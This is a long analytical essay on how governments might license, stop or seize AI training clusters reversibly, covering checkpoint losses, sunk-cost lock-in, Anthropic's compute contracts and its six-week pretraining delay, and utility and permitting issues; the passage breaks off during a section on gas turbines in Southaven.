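# Governing AI training clusters reversibly: lock-in, licensing, shutdown and seizure

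## Training clusters, the powers held over them, and what "reversible" means

A training cluster is a set of thousands of AI chips, joined by fast links and housed with their own cooling and power supply, that a developer uses to train an AI model. The chips and the processing power they supply are both called compute. Many proposals for governing AI work through clusters because the most capable models have needed very large ones, which are hard to hide. An overseer (a government, a regulator or perhaps an international body) would license the cluster, order it shut down or, as a last resort, seize it.

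Such control can fail in two ways. An overseer may grant a permission that it cannot in practice withdraw once the developer has spent billions of dollars relying on it. This is a form of lock-in, where changing course is so expensive or disruptive that a party stays on a course it would not now choose. The overseer may also stop or confiscate a cluster, learn that the danger was smaller than it feared, and be unable to return what it took. Both failures matter most while nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because an overseer that can undo its decisions can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

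### The parts of a cluster

One of the largest sites is in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe began building it in June 2024, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses it. Under the published plan, the site was to have eight buildings totaling about 4 million square feet, a 1.2-gigawatt grid connection, and gas turbines for backup power (Crusoe, 2025). Each building would hold up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a single network. Liquid piped directly to the chips cools them, and the water recirculates in a closed loop.

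*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks the site's construction building by building, using satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that the first building was fully operational in September 2025 and the last two around the beginning of November 2026. The site now has 824 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and cost about $31.2 billion. Its chips together have roughly the computing power of 1.02 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that analysts use as a unit of measure.

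A site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses more power than Abilene but has less computing output. It serves Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, and is cooled by air rather than liquid. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts it at 1,037 megawatts, 818,000 H100-equivalents and $39.3 billion in October 2026, and projects 1,925 megawatts and $72.9 billion by early 2028. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. All of these figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure for Abilene, estimated at 824 megawatts, could well be 600 or 1,100.

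Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. On that split, about $21 billion of Abilene's cost is for equipment that could in principle be removed, and about $10 billion is for things fixed to the site. Lancium developed the campus and its grid connection, Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so an order addressed to any one of these companies also affects the others.

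A network turns a hall of chips into a cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the network Meta built to connect more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) across several neighbouring buildings. A signal between chips in different buildings takes about 30 times as long as a signal between chips in the same rack. Engineers therefore place the chips that exchange data most often close together, and let only the less urgent traffic cross between buildings. Moving the chips to another site would destroy this arrangement, which is part of what the owner paid for.

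Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change, exchange their results and update the weights. At Meta, one step takes about 20 seconds. Usually, all the chips must be working at the same time, and a single failure sends the whole run back to its last saved state.

Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out a difference visible from outside: inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve their customers, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site. But the same site can do both, and Epoch AI cautions that a whole data centre need not be devoted to one training run. Stopping a site can therefore interrupt both. A training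 run can wait for a week and lose only time, but the people and businesses that rely on an inference service lose a week of service that can't be restored afterwards.

### Why compute became the point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. It compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people on whether an overseer can detect each one, measure it and deny people access to it, and whether only a few firms supply it. The paper rates only compute high on all four counts. It also argues for acting at the training stage. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and anyone who holds the weights can copy them, so an overseer that waits until a model is in use has little hope of finding every copy.

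Detection has held up fairly well. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres from above by their cooling equipment, rows of diesel generators and adjacent substations, then checks permit files for details. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI is a private group that works mostly from public sources and concentrates on large and recent sites, so a government that can demand records ought to do better. Sastry and colleagues conceded that to learn what runs on the chips, an overseer also needs reports from the owner, which raise privacy problems.

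Computing power is easy to measure in principle, since anyone with access to a cluster can count its chips and look up their speed. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

In 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's share of that market is now too narrow a measure, because the largest known site by power, New Carlisle, contains Amazon's chips, and Epoch AI notes that Google also uses its own. Ansari argues that manufacturing will not stay concentrated either, and that it may spread to more firms before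 engineers have built the control mechanisms that depend on its concentration. Better algorithms also weaken control through chips, because they lower the amount of compute that a given ability requires. Heim and colleagues reply that, as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will still come from a small number of visible actors. That seems right for the frontier, but it gives little reassurance about the models just behind it.

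Of the four properties, exclusion matters most for stopping and seizing compute. Whoever physically holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and a chip that one party is using is unavailable to others. Nobody can withhold a published algorithm this way. Exclusion lets an overseer take compute away, but none of the four properties shows whether the overseer can return it in working order.

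### Three powers and four questions

Licensing is the power to require permission to build or run a cluster. Local offices already hold a small part of this power through building and air-quality permits, and a national AI regulator could hold the rest. Shutdown is the power to order an operator to stop running a model, a workload or a whole site. A regulator or a court could hold this power under a statute. Seizure is the power to take custody of chips, data or buildings. A government could hold this power under a court order or an emergency law, but an international agency could hold it only if states granted it by treaty.

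How reversible any use of these powers is depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What does the operator get back?
2. At what cost?
3. How fast?
4. By whose decision?

The operator might get back its chips, its working cluster or its training run, and it may recover one without another. A government that returns 100,000 chips on pallets has restored the property but not the cluster, since someone must still rebuild the network and test it. The cost includes the lost work, the repairs and the wait, and it matters whether the operator or the public pays. Delay adds to the cost, and some losses become permanent after a certain time. For example, a six-month delay in a fast-moving market may do harm that returning the equipment cannot repair.

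People most easily forget that reversing a control takes a decision. If an order expires on a fixed date, the overseer must make its case again to continue it, whereas if the order stands until somebody lifts it, the operator must make the case for lifting it. The design of the controls can also affect how hard a stop is to reverse. Heim and colleagues describe a speculative scheme in which several parties would share a cryptographic "start switch", with votes and vetoes over the riskiest training runs. If every party had a veto, any one of them could stop a run, but restarting it would require all of them to agree. Such a scheme might be a good safeguard against reckless training, but its stops would be hard to reverse. In the same article, Heim and colleagues call for regular review of controls on compute and for the chance to challenge them in court, both of which would let somebody other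 than the official who made the original decision reverse it.

"Reversible" can mean two things here. A permission is revocable if the overseer can in practice withdraw it, and a stop or seizure is restorable if the operator can afterwards recover what it had. Neither implies the other. A regulator might easily withdraw a licence from a small company that then goes bankrupt and sells its chips, in which case the licence was revocable but its withdrawal was not restorable. A regulator might also be able to restore everything after a stop, yet never dare to order one because too many jobs and services depend on the site.

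"Temporary" and "compensable" are often used in place of these terms, but they mean different things. "Temporary" means only that a measure has an end date, and "compensable" means that money replaces the loss.

Suppose a data centre's five-year air-quality permit for its backup generators lapses. The permission was temporary from the start. Whether it was also revocable depends on whether the overseer would really let the site shut down after the fifth year, or would renew the permit regardless because the site had become too important. If the site does stop, the stop has no end date, even though the permission did. The stop is still restorable, because a new permit would put the operator back where it was after some paperwork and idle time. The permit office decides whether to issue that permit and how quickly. If the standards become stricter during the gap, however, the new permit will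 restore less than the operator had.

A pause in a training run can be restorable without being temporary. If the overseer orders a pause "until further notice", the run can be almost perfectly restorable, because the operator keeps a saved copy and can continue from it when the order ends. A ninety-day pause is temporary but may be less restorable, for instance if the operator rents its chips and the owner rents them to someone else in the meantime.

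A destroyed chip is compensable, within limits, but not restorable. The owner can buy a replacement only at the market price and when one is available, and Sastry and colleagues stress that suppliers cannot increase the output of advanced chips quickly. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, gives market data from Silicon Data in which the hourly rent of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. A payment based on January's rate would have bought about a third less chip time by August. A power with an end date can still have permanent effects, as when inspectors destroy chips under a thirty-day order.

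### What an abrupt stop costs a training run

A paused run can be restored from a saved copy called a checkpoint. Developers make checkpoints anyway, because chips break. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for a run on 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. Meta's system writes a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. The file holds the weights, the state of the optimiser (the figures the training algorithm uses to work out its next adjustments) and the run's place in its data. With these, the run resumes from the saved step as though nothing had happened since.

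So the most that an abrupt stop can destroy is the work done since the last checkpoint. Take a run on 100,000 chips, enough to fill two of Abilene's eight buildings, and suppose that the operator saves every 30 minutes. If somebody cuts the power a moment before the next save, each chip loses half an hour:

100,000 chips × 0.5 hours = 50,000 chip-hours

At a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is $125,000. A stop at a random moment falls on average halfway between two saves, so it loses 25,000 chip-hours and costs half as much. According to *Checkmate* (2025), when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, a failure with half-hourly checkpoints would have meant repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average. Scaled up to 100,000 chips, this comes to the same 25,000 chip-hours.

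The price is the least certain number here. A rate of $2.50 an hour is within the range of H100 rental prices in 2026, but Abilene has newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius set its on-demand rate for Nvidia's B300 at $9.50 an hour from October. At that rate, the worst case rises to $475,000.

The half-hour interval is also an assumption, and smaller clusters save less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured 23 abnormal stops on a cluster of 504 GPUs and found a mean loss of 0.98 hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the same loss on 100,000 chips would cost $245,000. Unexpected failures late in the interval lost two to three hours of work, while runs that operators ended themselves shortly after a checkpoint lost only three to six minutes. An overseer can therefore avoid nearly all of the loss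 by giving the operator enough time to finish one more save before stopping.

There is a reason to expect large clusters to save more often than small ones. Suppose that a save takes a time δ and that failures come on average every M hours. An operator that saves every T hours spends a share δ/T of its time on saving and, on average, a share T/2M on work that it has to repeat. The sum of the two is smallest when

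T = √(2δM)

The 504-GPU cluster failed about every 56 hours. If, for illustration, a save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be 82 minutes for that cluster and six minutes for one that failed every 18 minutes. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, the best interval shrinks with the square root of that number, and the chip-hours at risk grow only with the square root. A cluster a hundred times as large therefore puts about ten times as much work at risk. Meta can leave 33 minutes between saves because its newer method divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. After most failures, the failed group copies the current state from a healthy one while the rest keep training.

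A government order would stop all the groups together, so none could keep training and the run would have to restart from the checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart at this scale takes up to 10 minutes, which uses another 17,000 chip-hours, worth about $42,000. At the lower price, the lost work and restart would together cost at most about $167,000. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that two buildings at Abilene cost $7.8 billion.

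Stopping a training run therefore costs little under any of these assumptions, provided the operator still has the checkpoint and hardware to run it on. If the checkpoint is stored in a seized building, it goes into custody along with the chips. A copy held elsewhere survives the seizure, but it also lets the developer resume on another cluster, which may be what the overseer set out to prevent. The larger cost comes from waiting. In the example above, 100,000 idle chips lose $250,000 of rental value for every hour the order stands, twice the value of all the work the stop destroyed. The length of the wait depends on who has the authority to end it.

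## What ties a developer to a cluster it has built

A developer that stops its cluster saves very little, because it has already spent or promised most of the money. Economists call a cost "sunk" if stopping cannot recover it, and the textbook advice is to ignore such costs. By that advice, a company that has spent $38 billion on a cluster, and now suspects that its next model will be dangerous, should compare only the gains and losses still to come. If developers reason this way, the money they have already spent should not tie them to their clusters.

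In fact, ignoring sunk costs is what makes a finished cluster so hard to stop. Suppose that a cluster brings in revenue R each month. Let V be the monthly costs that end when the cluster stops, chiefly electricity. Let F be the monthly share of everything else, such as the equipment's loss of value, interest and rent. Before construction the developer can still avoid all of these costs, so it builds only if

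R > F + V

Once the cluster exists, F continues whether the chips run or not, and running them pays whenever

R > V

If revenue falls between the two thresholds, the developer regrets having built the cluster but keeps running it. This lock-in does not depend on a mistake in reasoning, although people do also keep spending on failing projects out of pride.

### What an idle gigawatt costs

How strongly this ties a developer to its cluster depends on how far apart the thresholds are. One example is a cluster with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which costs $38 billion by Epoch AI's figure. The example assumes that the equipment lasts five years and the rest of the cluster lasts 15, the middle of the 10 to 20 years that Uptime Institute's *Mandated off-grid power could derail cloud expansion* (2026) gives as the useful life of a data centre. It also assumes, for illustration, an interest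 rate of 8% and a power price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

| Monthly item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value, servers and networking | $26 billion ÷ 60 | $433 million |
| Loss of value, building and utility works | $12 billion ÷ 180 | $67 million |
| Interest | $38 billion × 8% ÷ 12 | $253 million |
| Total that continues while idle | | $753 million |
| Electricity saved by idling | 1,000 MW × 730 hours × $60 | $44 million |

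Switching everything off therefore saves about 6% of the cluster's ongoing costs. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the saving to only 12%. A company that bought the cluster with its own cash pays no interest, but it gives up the return it could have earned on the money elsewhere.

The lost revenue is larger than any of these items. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. At that rate, a gigawatt site would bring in nearly $2 billion a month. Abilene's ratio of chips to power gives a similar figure. A gigawatt there would hold the equivalent of about 1.24 million H100s, which would earn $2.3 billion a month if customers rented them all continuously at $2.50 an hour each.

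On these figures, a developer needs about $797 million a month in revenue to justify building the cluster, but only $44 million, plus some staff and maintenance, to justify running it once built. This difference also affects how much accident risk the developer will accept. With revenue of $2 billion a month, the monthly surplus is about $1.2 billion for a planned cluster and nearly $2 billion for a finished one. A developer that put the expected cost of an accident at $1.5 billion a month would therefore abandon the plan but keep running a cluster it had already built.

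The same delay therefore costs much less before the chips arrive. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt site a year late costs $543 million, or about 5.5% of the site's value over its life. The chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so little capital sits idle and most of the revenue is delayed rather than lost. If the same site stood idle for a year just after opening, it would forgo up to $2.4 billion at the opening rate, more than four times as much. The owner might recover some of that if it could run the chips for an extra year at the end of their lives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the period when delay is less costly to shrink, because operators that sign longer contracts with chip designers may have to accept chips on fixed dates and store them if the power is late.

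### How long the parts last

The five-year life of the equipment is the most disputed number in the table. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years, even though Nvidia releases new designs every two or three years. The companies have also disagreed with each other. At the start of 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

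Rental prices in 2026 support the longer estimates. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so on Burry's view it should have been close to worthless by the time Silicon Data recorded the rise in rents. But the rise came during a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what a four-year-old chip would earn if demand fell or suppliers caught up.

The dispute over useful life changes how much the idle cluster loses. With a three-year life, the servers and networking lose $722 million in value a month, and the total loss while the cluster is idle rises to about $1.04 billion a month. With a six-year life, the total falls to $681 million. Electricity still comes to between 4% and 6% of the total in either case.

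Why a chip loses value matters more. If better chips make it obsolete, it loses value as quickly idle as in use, and a six-month stop uses up six months of its life. If use wears it out, an idle chip keeps most of its remaining life, and the stop costs little more than interest and delayed revenue. Burry's argument is about obsolescence, so anyone who accepts it should expect long stops to be hard to undo. Anyone who thinks old chips will go on earning for years should worry less about long stops.

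The equipment's short life also loosens the tie at regular intervals. After about five years, the developer has to decide whether to spend another $26 billion on equipment, and by then the old equipment has very little value left to lose. An overseer could ask for changes at the least cost then. The choice is still less free than it was at the beginning, because the building and grid connection are already there. The developer compares the revenue with the price of new chips alone, rather than the $38 billion a newcomer would pay.

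Power plants last much longer than chips. The Uptime Institute puts their useful life at 30 to 50 years or more, so a plant built for one campus could outlast six to ten generations of chips. If the campus closes early, the plant may become a stranded asset, meaning one that loses its value before the end of its expected life because rules or markets change. A plant on the public grid can sell its power to other customers. But roughly a third of announced US data centre projects plan to generate power off the grid, according to research cited by the Uptime Institute, and the owner of an isolated plant has no other customer at hand. The institute adds that more efficient chips could strand such plants even without a shutdown order.

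### Contracts that require payment for unused capacity

Developers rent much of their compute, but Anthropic's contracts suggest that renting leaves them no freer than owning would. The company went public in November 2026, and its prospectus gave an unusually full account of what it owes. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology companies together to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026.

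About half of Anthropic's total compute commitments, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Chips installed in 2026 will be near the end of a five-year life by the end of 2031, so much of the other half is presumably for later chips and for buildings. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) describes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals that don't set a fixed amount.

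The contracts differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) went through them one by one. These are the seven largest with a stated amount, as the prospectus gave them in October:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
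| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After an unfixed breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
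| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After an unfixed breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda does not secure its site in time; otherwise for breach or late delivery |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the total at $276 billion, after an amendment in early November that put Google's share at $121.3 billion. Reuters, which had seen an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, reported that about 80% of a $518 billion total was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The main exception is the SpaceXAI deal, which Anthropic can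 end with 90 days' notice once the initial periods are over. At full delivery the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic would pay around $9.3 billion over the notice period and be released from the rest.

Anthropic can use nearly all the other exits only when the supplier fails. A regulator's order to stop training would not give it an exit, so Anthropic would presumably keep paying. If an order closed a supplier's site instead, Anthropic might stop paying because, as Sean points out, cash moves only when the supplier hands over capacity, which a closed site cannot provide. Clauses on government action could change this, but an overseer's choice of which company to order may also determine which one bears the loss.

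When a developer decides whether to run a cluster, a payment it owes either way counts the same as money already spent, but the developer still has to find the cash. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion over a year. Even if revenue held steady, the year's compute payments would take all of it. The revenue is also much less secure than the payments, because many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use.

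Anthropic has a large cash reserve. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand before the share sale, enough for almost two years of compute payments at the coming year's rate. A stop of a few months would hurt the company without bankrupting it. A developer with more debt and less cash could go bankrupt before anybody lifted the order.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its total obligations rose by another $5.5 billion between the amendments of 2 and 10 November. Projects that fall through tend to do so early. Uptime reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of some new data centres, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that delays before opening can force lenders and developers to renegotiate a deal,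 or can end it.

### Rivals that keep going

Even a developer with no debts or minimum payments would have a reason not to stop while its rivals continue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the advantage of speed as cumulative, because having more compute earlier leads to better models, which bring in customers and revenue and help build the next models. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. A company that believes this will expect to lose more than a month's revenue if it stops for a month.

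Pressure from rivals, unlike pressure from contracts, depends on who else stops. An American company that pauses alone for three months may lose its place to competitors that are only a few months behind, but if a regulator stops all the American companies for that long, their order stays roughly the same. A general rule can therefore remove much of this pressure at home, although it does not release developers from their contracts.

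The usual objection to limiting American compute is that an American regulator cannot stop Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American developers and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from published techniques, train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The argument is weaker for a long stop, since Chinese developers could eventually catch up and continue on their own.

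### Tied to using compute, but perhaps not to training

A developer that gives up a training run doesn't have to switch its cluster off. It can use the chips to serve customers, do other research on them or rent them out. If these uses bring in nearly as much, the contracts and ageing equipment tie the developer to using its compute, but hardly to training a particular model. By giving up the run, it then loses only the difference in value between the best use of the chips and the next best. That may be a small part of the $2 billion a month a developer forgoes by leaving a gigawatt of capacity idle.

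Anthropic's own practice supports this. The company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", in the prospectus's words, and its software can spread work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that demand exceeds the compute available. Anthropic's operating result went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. That quarter it also bought $5 billion of short-term compute, as Rijo reports, although such compute usually costs more per unit. Since it was willing to pay extra for more compute, it would not have trouble finding work for its own chips.

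A developer can also rent its cluster to another company, even a competitor. SpaceXAI develops its own models, but it agreed to rent Nvidia chips it owns to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month, whatever it first meant them for. The agreement totals $120.5 billion.

A developer can redirect only so much compute to customers at once. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to paying customers. Moving all of the former to customers would make their share about 3.4 times as large, whereas Anthropic's spending on compute for customers grew 2.3-fold over the previous year. The chip shortage probably held that growth back, so some of the extra capacity would sell immediately, but Anthropic would have to lower prices to sell all of it quickly.

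If a rule stopped large training runs at every company, developers would all be looking for customers and tenants for their clusters at the same time, and rents would fall just when they needed the income. Market prices from 2026 are therefore a good guide to what one company would lose by stopping alone, but they understate the losses from an industry-wide stop.

Equipment built for training is not perfectly interchangeable with equipment for inference. Most inference makes little use of the fast links that a training cluster's owner has paid for. Security can further limit how a cluster is reused. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters so that their weights are harder to steal. The company could not easily serve the public from such a cluster without giving up some of that isolation.

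The alternative uses also become less profitable over time. Customers pay for a model partly because it is among the best, so a developer that stops training new models can sell inference profitably for some months before it begins to lose business to competitors that kept training. Redirecting the chips makes a short stop cheap, but during a stop of several years the developer would be selling an ageing model on ageing chips while still owing the contract minimums.

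### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic provided a test on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out the decision alongside proposals for legislation. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve protection of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend, and no incident had prompted it.

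Anthropic delayed the run with roughly $900 billion of commitments outstanding, so those commitments did not force it to train on schedule. It could delay the run because the chips stayed in use for smaller-scale research and for serving customers. Dozens of engineers moved from work on capabilities to work on safety and security. Switching off all the compute that Anthropic used for training, research and internal work for six weeks would have cost about $1.4 billion at the rate of the first half of 2026, when that compute cost at least $5.9 billion. Delaying one run while the other work continued must have cost much less.

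It also did much less to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is so much smaller than the delay because research continues in the meantime, and what the company learns improves the model it later trains.

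Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial". He is comparing the delay with one company's lead over its rivals, and American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project is instead asking when dangerous systems will arrive. A company can lose much of its lead without moving that date by more than a few days. Slowing the field was not the main purpose of the delay, and if the weights are safer in January, Anthropic will have got most of what it wanted.

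A second measure in the same essay suggests that a stop can have an effect without disrupting the developer much. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that this wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, unlike a single postponement. Neither kind of delay leaves chips idle, since the company can keep working with its older models.

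For this reason the AI Futures Project would rather cap the amount of compute that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would restrict the research that Anthropic's delay left running, and the developer could still sell the remaining capacity to customers. But the cap would have to be tight to have much effect, and the developer would then again have trouble finding enough customers. Amodei considers a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, to gain time for an agreement with China. We can't tell from Anthropic's delay which of them is right, because it was far from a complete pause.

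It may not have been much of a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. The company had released two versions of a new model on 9 November, which fits that reading but doesn't prove it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. But it accepts that the schedule did change, because the October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties.

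Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company at the close of trading, which obliged index funds to buy.

Anthropic also chose to delay before the run had begun, and set the terms itself. It says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it alone will judge that progress. A developer that wanted to keep training would have delayed at a different time or not at all, and would have had every reason to tell a regulator about its $900 billion in commitments.

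## What ties a government to the clusters it oversees

A regulator may have its own reasons to accept that argument. A government can keep the legal power to close a cluster but become unwilling to use it once its own armed forces, taxpayers or banks rely on the site.

The developer's two thresholds have a counterpart here. Let H be the harm a government expects from a cluster, and B the benefits it expects, such as tax revenue. While the cluster is only a plan, the government should refuse it if

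H > B

Once the cluster is running, a stop also disrupts whatever people have built around it in the meantime. If D is the cost of that disruption, stopping makes sense only if

H > B + D

When H lies between the two thresholds, the government is locked in. It would not approve the cluster today, but it leaves it running. When H is below B, the government wants the cluster, and leaving it alone is ordinary policy. The two cases are easy to confuse because the cluster keeps running in both. Nobody can measure H or B well, but we can ask what adds to D and by how much.

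### Jobs, taxes and household bills

Jobs and tax revenue mostly belong in B, since officials count on them before construction starts. They add to D only when people come to rely on them, as when a county borrows against future taxes. Their size is also in doubt, since Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, disputes the job numbers that supporters of large data centres promote, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026). A state that attracts a cluster with tax exemptions also gives up some of the revenue that would otherwise tie it to the site.

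The usual threat against regulation is that investment will go elsewhere. Opponents of California's new data centre laws made this threat in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. It is credible for a planned cluster but much less so for a finished one, which is expensive to move and worth running even under substantial regulation. A government is therefore in a stronger position to negotiate conditions after construction, even though closing the site becomes harder. Developers can foresee this, so they have reason to want legal protection before they build.

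Electricity bills are a more direct source of lock-in. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for one campus and plans to recover the money over 30 years. If the campus closes after five years, about $833 million is still unpaid. If a million households cover the balance, each pays $833, or about $33 a year for 25 years, before interest. A regulator that closed the campus would raise those households' bills.

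Some states are trying to prevent this. Florida's law of May 2026 requires the state's utility regulator to set rates and terms that make each very large customer pay its full cost of service, including new transmission and generation. California passed similar rules in September as part of a package of seven laws, described in National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026). A permitting bill in the US Senate would also make developers pay more of the cost of grid upgrades, according to National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026). The bill cleared a Senate procedural vote by 73 to 25 in November, but its fate in the House is uncertain.

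These rules free the overseer to close a campus only if the customer still has to pay afterwards. A rate that covers the full cost each month protects households while the campus is running. To protect them after it closes, the utility also needs an exit fee or a deposit large enough to cover the unpaid balance. Such terms tie the developer to the campus instead of the government, since the developer would owe the utility for unused capacity much as it already owes its cloud suppliers. Campuses that generate their own power don't leave households with this bill, but they can create other problems, as one in Mississippi has.

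### The gas turbines at Southaven

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, put gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data centre across the state line in Memphis. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that it would need no air permits for them. The agency regarded the turbines as "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers. According to the NAACP's later lawsuit, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the company installed turbines from August to December and had at least 27 on site by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* notes that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said in January 2026 that turbines like these were not exempt.

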